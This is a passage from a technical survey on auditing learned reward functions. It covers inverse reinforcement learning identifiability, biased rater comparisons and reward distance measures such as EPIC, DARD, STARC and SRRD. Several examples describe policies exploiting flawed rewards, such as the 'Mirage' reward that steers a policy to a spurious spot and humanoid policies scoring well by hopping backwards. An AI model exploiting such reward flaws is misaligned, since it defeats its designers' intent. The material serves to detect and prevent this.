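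Rawat and Rust describe the same kind of failure in an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. GAIL, which rewards behaviour for looking like the expert's, failed completely after the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. The ant learned to crawl with a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which fits the reward and the shaping potential separately. However, Kang shows that AIRL is guaranteed to separate the reward from the potential only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

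### What different models of the demonstrator leave open

The size of the feedback class depends on how the auditor assumes the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate work it out for three common models of that choice.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator also takes into account that its later choices will be random. Feedback from either demonstrator determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither transformation changes how the reward ranks policies, so the ambiguity is harmless if developers use the reward in the same environment with the same discount factor.

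The feedback class is larger for an optimal demonstrator. If the data show every optimal action, they determine which policies are optimal but usually not how the others rank. If the demonstrator always takes the same one of several equally good actions, the data may not even determine the optimal policies, because an action they never take could be just as good or far worse. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses, provided that the assumed link between the two is right.

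### When a normalization is innocuous

Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for instance at zero. The choice probabilities give the differences in Q-value between the anchor and the other actions. The anchor's known reward then gives one equation per state for that state's value. Subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value gives the other rewards.

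Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". They seem to have different uses in mind. Any behaviour that fits the model without an anchor also fits with one, so a wrong anchor never shows up as a poor fit, but it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the driver example, setting the rewards for the tunnel road and both later stretches to zero gives exactly the reward function that failed after the roadworks.

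Some predictions about changed conditions, which economists call counterfactuals, stay correct even when the anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that data can identify some counterfactuals even when they don't identify the rewards. The algebra of shaping suggests that this happens when the transitions stay the same and a known amount is added to some rewards, because all the candidates still differ only by shaping and predict the same behaviour. For example, a toll of 2 on the bridge road lowers the driver's log-odds of taking it from 1 to −1 under either reward.

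With a percentage change, however, the two rewards give different results. Halving the reward for the stretch after the bridge lowers it from 3 to 1.5, so the real driver would take the bridge road only 38% of the time. The normalized reward for that stretch is zero, so halving it changes nothing and the prediction stays at 73%.

An anchor is more credible when there is a reason for its value. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialized fiction, who can stop at any episode. A reader who stops gets no further reward from the story and enters a state they never leave, so zero is a natural value for both stopping and what follows. Similarly, a researcher could take the cost of a new engine from a bus company's accounts.

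### Observing a second environment

Watching the same driver after the roadworks shows which explanation is right. Before the swap, the bridge road and the stretch after the bridge were together worth 1 more than the tunnel road and the stretch after the tunnel. After the swap, the bridge road and the stretch that used to follow the tunnel are together worth 1 less than the tunnel road and the stretch that used to follow the bridge. Adding the two equations shows that the driver values the two roads equally, and subtracting them shows that the stretch originally after the bridge is worth 1 more than the other stretch.

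Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two demonstrators who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown function v, and setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for every state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an additive constant. If the equations have no solution, that contradicts the assumption of a shared reward, so checking for a solution can be the basis of a specification test.

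Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that a computer can check for whether the two environments "differ enough". For each action, let T₁ and T₂ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The auditor places I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂ for each action and stacks the results. The data identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are independent, with the missing one corresponding to the constant.

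In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The researchers also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid world, either by changing how often moves went astray or by changing only the discount factor, which works if the actions differ enough in their effects on the next state.

When transition probabilities are estimated, the rank can be misleading because tiny errors can make dependent columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close it is to losing another rank, to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. ε bounds the error in each transition matrix, and k is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this singular value must exceed about 2.5ε. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations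 are nearly dependent, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

Observing behaviour under a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time and the payoff at the end is known, the way behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this requires every state to be reachable at a common time and the available actions to produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

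### What no number of environments can reveal

Sometimes part of the state, like the weather, changes independently of what the demonstrator does. Rolland and colleagues prove that in this case no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant. A farmer's enjoyment of sunshine never affects which crop the farmer plants, so planting decisions can't reveal it.

Full identification isn't always necessary, though. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition, this one for transfer to a new environment. Roughly, if watching a demonstrator in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, then every reward that fits the old data is good enough there. This condition lets an auditor compute the comparison between the feedback class and the use class.

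The researchers tested it on a model of a company that chooses how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. The model had 400 states, so identification required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. The condition for transfer still held in a third environment with much more volatile productivity. They also showed that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) was enough to recover it exactly, with no free constant. This restriction helps only if the true reward has that form.

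In a grid world with wind, observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns was enough to learn a reward that transfers to any other wind pattern. It would presumably not be enough if the system could control the wind, because the learned reward might contain a large arbitrary bonus for a west wind, which is harmless only while nobody can produce one. This suggests that an auditor should check whether the trained system can influence anything the demonstrators could not.

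These rank checks require a list of all states, which isn't feasible for a deep network that takes text or images as input. The design principle is to collect feedback in situations where rival explanations predict different choices, including some situations that resemble the intended use, and it probably carries over to these networks.

### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry model leaves little undetermined by comparisons because it makes strong assumptions about how raters choose. In Xing's model, repeating a comparison determines only the sum η + βΔ, not the default lean η, the attention β or the gap in intended reward Δ separately. If ten thousand raters split evenly, the two responses could be equally good, the raters could be missing a large difference, or their default lean could be cancelling out a difference.

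Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every reward fits every set of choice probabilities. One can pick any scores and attention levels, then set each default to make up the remaining log-odds. For example, if the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit with attention 0.1 and no defaults. The reversed scores 0, 1 and 2 fit equally well with the same attention and defaults of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Using a larger network or collecting more labels of the same kind can't show which scores are right. A Bayesian prior can favor one set, but that preference comes from the prior rather than the data.

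If defaults are ruled out and attention is positive but can still differ from pair to pair, the scores must agree with every majority. The data then determine the order of any two responses that raters compared, but not the size of the gap between their scores. In the example, scores of 100, 1 and 0 also fit, with attention of about 0.001 for A and B, 0.1 for B and C, and 0.002 for A and C. This ambiguity is harmless for best-of-n selection but not for KL-regularized fine-tuning, which responds to the size of the gaps.

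The earlier example of raters who liked B's format illustrates a general result. If raters pay equal attention β to every pair and each response i has an appeal bᵢ unrelated to its intended reward Rᵢ, the default for a pair is the difference in appeal. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores of βRᵢ + bᵢ then fit the choices perfectly. These scores also predict held-out choices perfectly, but they rank the response with lower intended reward higher whenever its extra appeal exceeds β times the difference in reward.

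| Feedback and assumption | What it leaves open | Use where this is harmless | Use where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, all optimal actions shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Finding an optimal policy in the same environment | Ranking other policies |
| Demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Ranking policies in the same environment | Training in a changed environment |
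| The same, in two sufficiently different environments, with rewards that depend on state and action | An additive constant | Continuing tasks in new environments | Tasks that can end early |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry exactly right | Per-prompt shifts | KL-regularized fine-tuning | One threshold for all prompts |
| Comparisons of every pair, attention varies, no defaults | The size of the gaps | Best-of-n selection | KL-regularized fine-tuning |
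| Comparisons, defaults unrestricted | Everything | None that depends on the reward | Any that does |

Resolving the ambiguity requires information from outside the choices. One possibility, which follows from Xing's formula, is to show raters the same content in two formats. The intended gap is then zero by design, so the log-odds measure the default lean directly. This plays the same role as an anchor action and has a similar weakness, because the lean may differ for other content.

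Response times may also help reveal the size of a difference. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot responses, so it is uncertain how well response times would work for reward models.

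### When the assumed demonstrator is slightly wrong

The results for demonstrations assume that the auditor knows how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when this assumption is wrong in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards are already nearly unrelated.

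If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is provably impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5 in the learned reward. This holds for the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models in any environment where actions affect the next state.

The reason, as in the previous section, is that shaping cancels at only one discount factor. Suppose a demonstrator uses 0.91 and the developers assume 0.90. The learned reward may contain shaping with a potential of −1,000 in some state, which has no effect on the fit at 0.90. If the developers train a system at 0.91, a bonus of 10 remains for every visit to that state, which could outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1. Training at 0.90 avoids this bonus, but the *intended* reward may contain a term that cancels only at the demonstrator's 0.91. That term would matter at 0.90, and the demonstrator's behaviour would not have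 revealed it.

The same result holds for transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. With rewards like the previous section's 502 and −498, a developer who misjudges a transition probability by one percentage point could be off by 10 in the reward. The demonstrator's beliefs about the probabilities also matter. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and instead inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from their serves.

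Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a temperature of 1 chooses an action 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse a reward with its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour avoids this problem when the set of possible rewards is broad enough. A wrong temperature, however, does not change the order of policies, because it only rescales the learned reward.

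These are worst-case results, and a fitting method that favours small rewards is unlikely to add a potential of −1,000 for no reason. The more optimistic paper discussed earlier, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gives conditions under which the reward error stays proportional to the model error. Skalse and Abate object that one of those conditions, strong log-concavity, may not hold in practice, and that the paper's distance measure can be tiny between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. They accept that limiting the possible rewards could rule out the worst cases, as long as the limits don't exclude the true reward. Until an auditor can justify such limits, it seems sensible to refit the reward with several plausible discount factors and transition models and compare the resulting policies.

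### Putting a price on the ambiguity

When the feedback class contains rewards outside the use class, the resulting loss may still be small. Lazzati and Metelli propose to measure the ambiguity by the largest loss it could cause in the intended use, across all rewards consistent with the feedback, and to choose the reward that minimizes this worst-case loss.

In the driver example, suppose a navigation system must recommend a route after the roadworks without having seen the driver's new choices. The bridge road is best if the driver likes the road itself, and the tunnel road is best if the driver likes the destination. Either recommendation loses 1 if the explanation behind it is wrong. If there were also a ferry that was 0.2 worse than the best route under both explanations, recommending it would reduce the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.2.

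The worst-case loss depends on which rewards the auditor keeps as candidates. If the defaults are unrestricted, Xing's model rules out none of them, so the loss can be as large as the intended use allows. But if the auditor has good evidence that no default lean exceeds 0.3 in log-odds, then a response that beats another in more than about 57% of comparisons must have the higher intended reward, because the lean alone couldn't produce such a majority. Only closer pairs can still be in the wrong order, and the auditor can work out how much the intended use would lose if they were.

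## Removing the harmless part and measuring what remains

An auditor who knows which changes to a reward are harmless can remove them from two rewards before comparing them. The auditor usually starts by mapping each reward to a canonical form, one representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by harmless additions such as potential shaping. The auditor then divides each canonical form by a measure of its size, which removes positive scaling, and measures the distance between the two results. If the original rewards differ only by harmless changes, this distance is zero.

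### EPIC, term by term

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first distance of this kind, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the auditor chooses. The second term is the average reward for leaving s′, discounted by one step, and the third is the average reward for leaving s. The last term is the same for every transition and removes any constant.

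To see why shaping disappears, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward and let m be the average of Φ. The four terms change by

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

which sum to zero. This works for any potential and any transition probabilities.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, and converts it into the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so it needs no separate step. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

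A made-up example has two states, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and uniform sampling. At each step the system chooses which state to be in next. The intended reward gives 1 for every move that ends in state 1. The second reward is the intended one shaped with Φ = (0, 10), and the third gives reward for switching states.

| Reward | 0→0, 0→1, 1→0, 1→1 | Canonical form | Root-mean-square distance from intended | EPIC distance from intended |
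|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0, 10, −10, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For the shaped reward, the average for leaving state 0 is 5, the average for leaving state 1 is −5, and the overall average is 0. The transition 0→1 therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for the intended reward. (It is a coincidence that both distances for the wrong reward are 0.71.)

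As in the earlier example of raw score distances, the harmless reward looks worse than the wrong one until the auditor removes the shaping. A system that starts in state 0 and optimizes the shaped reward moves to state 1 and stays there, earning an intended return of 10. If it optimizes the wrong reward, it alternates between the states forever and earns an intended return of 5.3.

### How much regret a small distance rules out

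Regret is how much intended reward is lost by optimizing the learned reward instead. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the intended reward's values. K says how thin the coverage is. At every time step, the optimal policies for the two rewards may make a transition at most K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition that the distribution leaves out entirely, no K is large enough and the bound fails.

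In the two-state example, each transition has a coverage of 1/4 and a policy can make one with certainty, so K is 4. For the wrong reward, the bound is at least 320, although no policy can lose more than 10. The distance would have to fall to about 0.02 before the bound dropped below 10. The bound is mostly useful as a qualitative result, which shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments with different transition probabilities, as long as the coverage is broad enough.

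No matching lower bound holds in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the system does, all policies earn the same return and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

Gleave and colleagues tested the EPIC distance in a simulated maze where a point must steer around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models in four ways on synthetic data, then trained fresh policies on each model with nine random seeds. They also moved the wall and trained again. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward under two coverage distributions, one from random actions and one from a mix of random and expert behaviour. Returns closer to zero are better.

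| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
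| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the good learned rewards from the bad ones. Evaluating a policy could have missed the problem, because the policies AIRL produces while learning the reward did well in the original maze (−5.4 and −5.1). Only policies trained from scratch revealed the fault.

The researchers designed Mirage, the reward in the last row, to look correct while being wrong. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so the distance was 0.017 under random coverage and practically zero under expert coverage. A policy trained on Mirage goes straight to that spot. Mixed coverage detected the error because expert behaviour moved the point around the wall and random behaviour then moved it off the expert's path.

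Another common check is to plot the total returns of two rewards against each other over many episodes. This can make equivalent rewards look different, because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each return and the starting state varies. In a simpler task, where a point moves along a line, the distance based on these returns was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001.

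### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC averages rewards over pairs of states chosen independently, so computing the averages requires rewards for physically impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network's training data contains no such moves, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a reward's values on impossible transitions can badly distort its EPIC distance. They wrote a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a task about steering between bouncing balls, a policy trained on this reward earned 12.2, compared with 9.6 for a policy trained on the true reward. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, nearly the value for unrelated rewards.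 A network fitted to the shaped reward by regression had a distance of 0.69, although its policy earned 12.0. When the researchers trained such a network on impossible transitions as well, the distance dropped to 0.014.

On a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned reward models in the wrong order. It assigned a distance of 0.18 to the model whose policy earned a return of 82, and a smaller distance of 0.17 to the model whose policy earned 33.

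Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick the next states:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the system could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, but the formula now stays close to transitions that occur. Only the last term can include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′.

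DARD gave distances of 0 for the reward with noise on impossible transitions and 0.03 for the regression model in the bouncing-balls task. For the robot arm, it ranked the two learned models correctly, but their distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064. An auditor could not easily infer from those distances that one policy earned less than half as much as the other.

DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment, and Wulfe and colleagues derive no regret bound for it. They also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in the point maze above. Subtracting the neighbours' rewards then leaves little except noise.

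### Matching the order of policies exactly

EPIC and DARD remove potential shaping and positive scaling. For ranking policies in one fixed environment, S′-redistribution is harmless too, and both methods count it as a difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove all three (the name is short for standardised reward comparison). One canonical form that works is

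c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random. Averaging over S′ takes out redistribution and the V terms take out shaping. The result is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's average choice in s, if that policy takes over afterwards. The auditor divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between them.

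A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies the same way. It also comes with bounds in both directions. Take any two policies where the learned reward rates the second at least as high as the first. The intended return lost by switching from the first to the second is at most

U × (best return − worst return) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment and the returns are those under the intended reward. There is also always some such pair whose loss is at least L times the same product, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

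Skalse and colleagues prove that neither bound holds for EPIC. The lower bound fails because some pairs of rewards order policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance. The upper bound fails because EPIC's regret bound grows with the size of the reward values, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies get almost the same return.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two states comes next, whatever the system does. Both rewards give 100 when the state stays the same and −100 when it changes. The intended reward also adds 1 for action a, while the learned reward adds 1 for action b. The system can't influence the coin flip, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the ±100 terms dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. STARC averages over the coin flip, which cancels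 those terms, and gives the largest possible distance.

EPIC is still right for some purposes. If the system later gained control over the next state, the ±100 would matter far more than the extra 1, and the two rewards would be nearly equivalent. EPIC therefore suits an auditor who doesn't know which environment the reward will be used in, while STARC is the better choice once that environment is known.

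Skalse and colleagues also criticize DARD. Its last term depends on s and s′ together in a way that potential shaping can't, so it is unclear whether the transformed reward orders policies the same way as the original. They construct a three-state loop in which two rewards agree on every possible transition, but DARD still gives them a nonzero distance.

To compare the methods, they generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and measured 49,152 pairs of rewards with 223 distances. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonical form above. Details of the last two steps mattered as much as the canonical form. Measuring size and distance with absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one choice of norms lowered the EPIC version's to 0.052.

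In a second experiment, on a continuous robot-arm task, sampling noise inflated the estimated STARC distances, so they can't be taken at face value. The estimated distance between the true reward and a copy changed only by shaping was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, which is the right order. An auditor could find this noise floor by first measuring the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself.

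### When most transitions are missing

A dataset usually covers a tiny part of all conceivable transitions. In a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 pairs of squares, but fewer than 400 of them are possible transitions for a system that moves one square at a time. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) use an example with eight states to show that missing transitions make EPIC's canonical rewards inaccurate. The reward is always 1 plus random shaping, so every canonical reward should be exactly 0. They were all 0 when the sample included every transition. When a third of the transitions were missing, the canonical reward for one transition had a standard deviation of 2.8 across 1,000 trials, and when 77% were missing, the standard deviation was 7.4.

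Their method, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), builds each average from transitions that follow one another in the data. Let S₁ be states that follow s′, and S₂ be non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions and S₄ the states that follow them. A first attempt at a canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

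This no longer cancels shaping, because the four sets have different average potentials. SRRD therefore adds four more terms,

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The potentials of S₁ to S₄ cancel against the first part and those of S₅ and S₆ cancel against each other. Only the last two terms pair states that need not follow one another, and the data always contain at least some of the transitions they use.

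The paper proves a theorem that favours SRRD. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error from leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof's worst-case limit on leftover shaping is 2M for all three methods. The ranking comes from dividing that limit by the largest value each canonical reward could take, which grows with the number of terms in its formula. Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that the order may not hold in practice.

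The experiments are more convincing. In two 20-by-20 grid environments, the researchers compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with far fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When movement was limited to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form. SRRD still did best when the researchers used unbiased averages or filled in missing rewards by regression.

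SRRD, EPIC and DARD were also tested on identifying which agent had produced some behaviour, by finding the most similar reward functions. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. For StarCraft II with game scores as rewards, the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. However, identifying an agent is a different goal from predicting regret.

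| Method | Harmless changes removed | What it needs | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | Rewards for arbitrary pairs of states | Upper, relative to the size of the rewards |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | A model of the environment | None |
| STARC | Shaping, scaling, S′-redistribution | Samples from the environment and expected returns for one policy | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |
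| SRRD | Shaping, scaling | A dataset of transitions | Upper; regret goes to zero with the distance |

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating STARC's expected returns can take almost as much compute as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. However, the policy can be fixed and simple, so an auditor only has to evaluate it once for each reward.

### Do smaller distances mean better policies?

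Researchers now use EPIC to score learned rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) applies it in a benchmark for predicting rewards from a written goal. The reward there depends only on the state, so the canonical form is R(s) + γR(s′) − R(s) − γE[R(S)]. This simplifies to γR(s′) minus a constant, so EPIC is just the Pearson distance between the two rewards.

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, use it on vision-language models that score how well an image matches a description of the goal. They fine-tuned the models to respect simple facts about each task, for example that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning equally far right, and ran five seeds per task.

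| Task | EPIC distance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Policies also learned faster with the fine-tuned rewards in all four tasks, so distance and performance improved together. But this evidence comes from one intervention in four environments, and the researchers had pretrained the reward models on the true rewards so that they would start out partly competent.

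*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a larger comparison. It studies methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises the code. The researchers ran four such methods on ten robot-manipulation tasks and four locomotion and control tasks, with ten seeds and five rounds each. They measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the task's reference reward, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy.

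The rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On the manipulation tasks, their distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within that range, however, closeness barely predicted which rewards did best. The pooled Spearman correlation between distance and benchmark rank was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. On the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

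These results don't necessarily contradict the maze experiment. In the maze, the distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 and separated working rewards from broken ones. The 2026 study compared rewards that had already passed a round of selection, which had removed most of the broken ones. Its transitions came from a competent policy, and similar coverage had failed to reveal the problem with Mirage. Benchmark scores also depend on how quickly a policy learns, which can change under harmless transformations that EPIC ignores by design. These explanations are inferences, but they suggest using a distance to catch gross errors, not to choose between several decent models.

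A reference reward can itself be a poor guide. In a humanoid benchmark from the same study, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A scripted policy earned a comparable amount by hopping backwards.

### Working without a reference reward

All of these experiments had a true or reference reward to compare with, which an auditor normally lacks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned models with each other and looking for clusters, reasoning that a reward several methods produce is more likely to be right. Jenner and Gleave (2022) are more cautious in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, noting that such comparisons can't show that any of the models is correct.

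Disagreement between two learned reward models is more informative than agreement. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from the intended reward. If they are 0.3 apart, at least one must be 0.15 or more from the intended reward, even if we don't know what that reward is. But two models that are only 0.01 apart could both be badly wrong in the same way.

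The way the models differ determines what a comparison can reveal. The easiest method is to retrain the model on the same data with a different random seed. The distance between these copies shows how much of the reward is due to chance. Training copies on separate halves of the data also shows estimation error. Neither method can detect a bias in the labels, because all the copies learn it. In the earlier example of raters who liked B's format, every copy would rank B first.

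Models trained on other data, such as judgments from different raters or the same content in a different format, can expose such a bias if those data don't share it. When the distance between two models is large, an auditor can list the transitions or responses that contribute most to it and examine those, though the distance alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

An auditor can test the measurement with hand-built rewards. A shaped and rescaled copy of the learned reward should be at a distance near zero from the original, and a reversed copy near the maximum. If they aren't, the sample is too small or the network's outputs on odd inputs are distorting the averages. An auditor can also build a reward that represents a suspected fault, such as scoring responses only by length, and measure its distance from the learned reward. These uses follow from the properties of the distances, and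 the robot-arm experiment with STARC worked in much the same way.

Sometimes the intended reward exists but is expensive to query, for example when an expert panel must judge each outcome. Gleave and colleagues propose building a stand-in from a limited number of queries. If the stand-in is within ε of the intended reward, any model's distance from the intended reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

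### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave's method needs no second reward. It searches the rewards equivalent to the learned one for the simplest, which a person then reads. The search adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the learned reward and adjusts Φ, which can be a small neural network, to minimize a measure of complexity. One such measure is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average difference between successive rewards, which favours smooth ones. The method only needs the reward model's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

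In the two-state example, minimizing the average absolute reward turns both the intended reward and its shaped version into about (−0.53, 0, 0, 0.53). Staying in state 1 gives a positive reward, staying in state 0 gives a negative reward of the same size, and switching gives zero. This differs from the form the designers wrote, but it is just as easy to read. The wrong reward is already minimal by this measure, and it clearly rewards switching.

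Jenner and Gleave tried the method in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching a corner. They added several kinds of shaping to this reward, including random potentials, and the search recovered a reward close to the original each time. The method also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grid, models trained on preference comparisons still looked very noisy after the search, with the goal only somewhat more visible, and shaping couldn't bring AIRL's rewards close to the true one. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the search made the learned rewards much easier to understand, but some noise remained. Because the search cleanly removed simple shaping from the true reward in the same task, the researchers conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward.

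The method is useful even when the simplified reward is hard to read, because complexity that remains after the search isn't due to shaping. A person still has to recognize when a simple reward is the wrong one. Shaping can also speed up or slow down learning, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from what the simplified version suggests.

### A version for language models

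STARC's canonical form is simpler for a chatbot that answers once. The response ends the episode, so there is no later value to include, and the form reduces to r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the average score of the responses that some fixed language model gives to prompt x. To estimate this, the auditor samples several responses to each prompt, scores them all with both reward models and subtracts each model's average for that prompt from its scores. A per-prompt shift changes the scores and their average equally, so it cancels.

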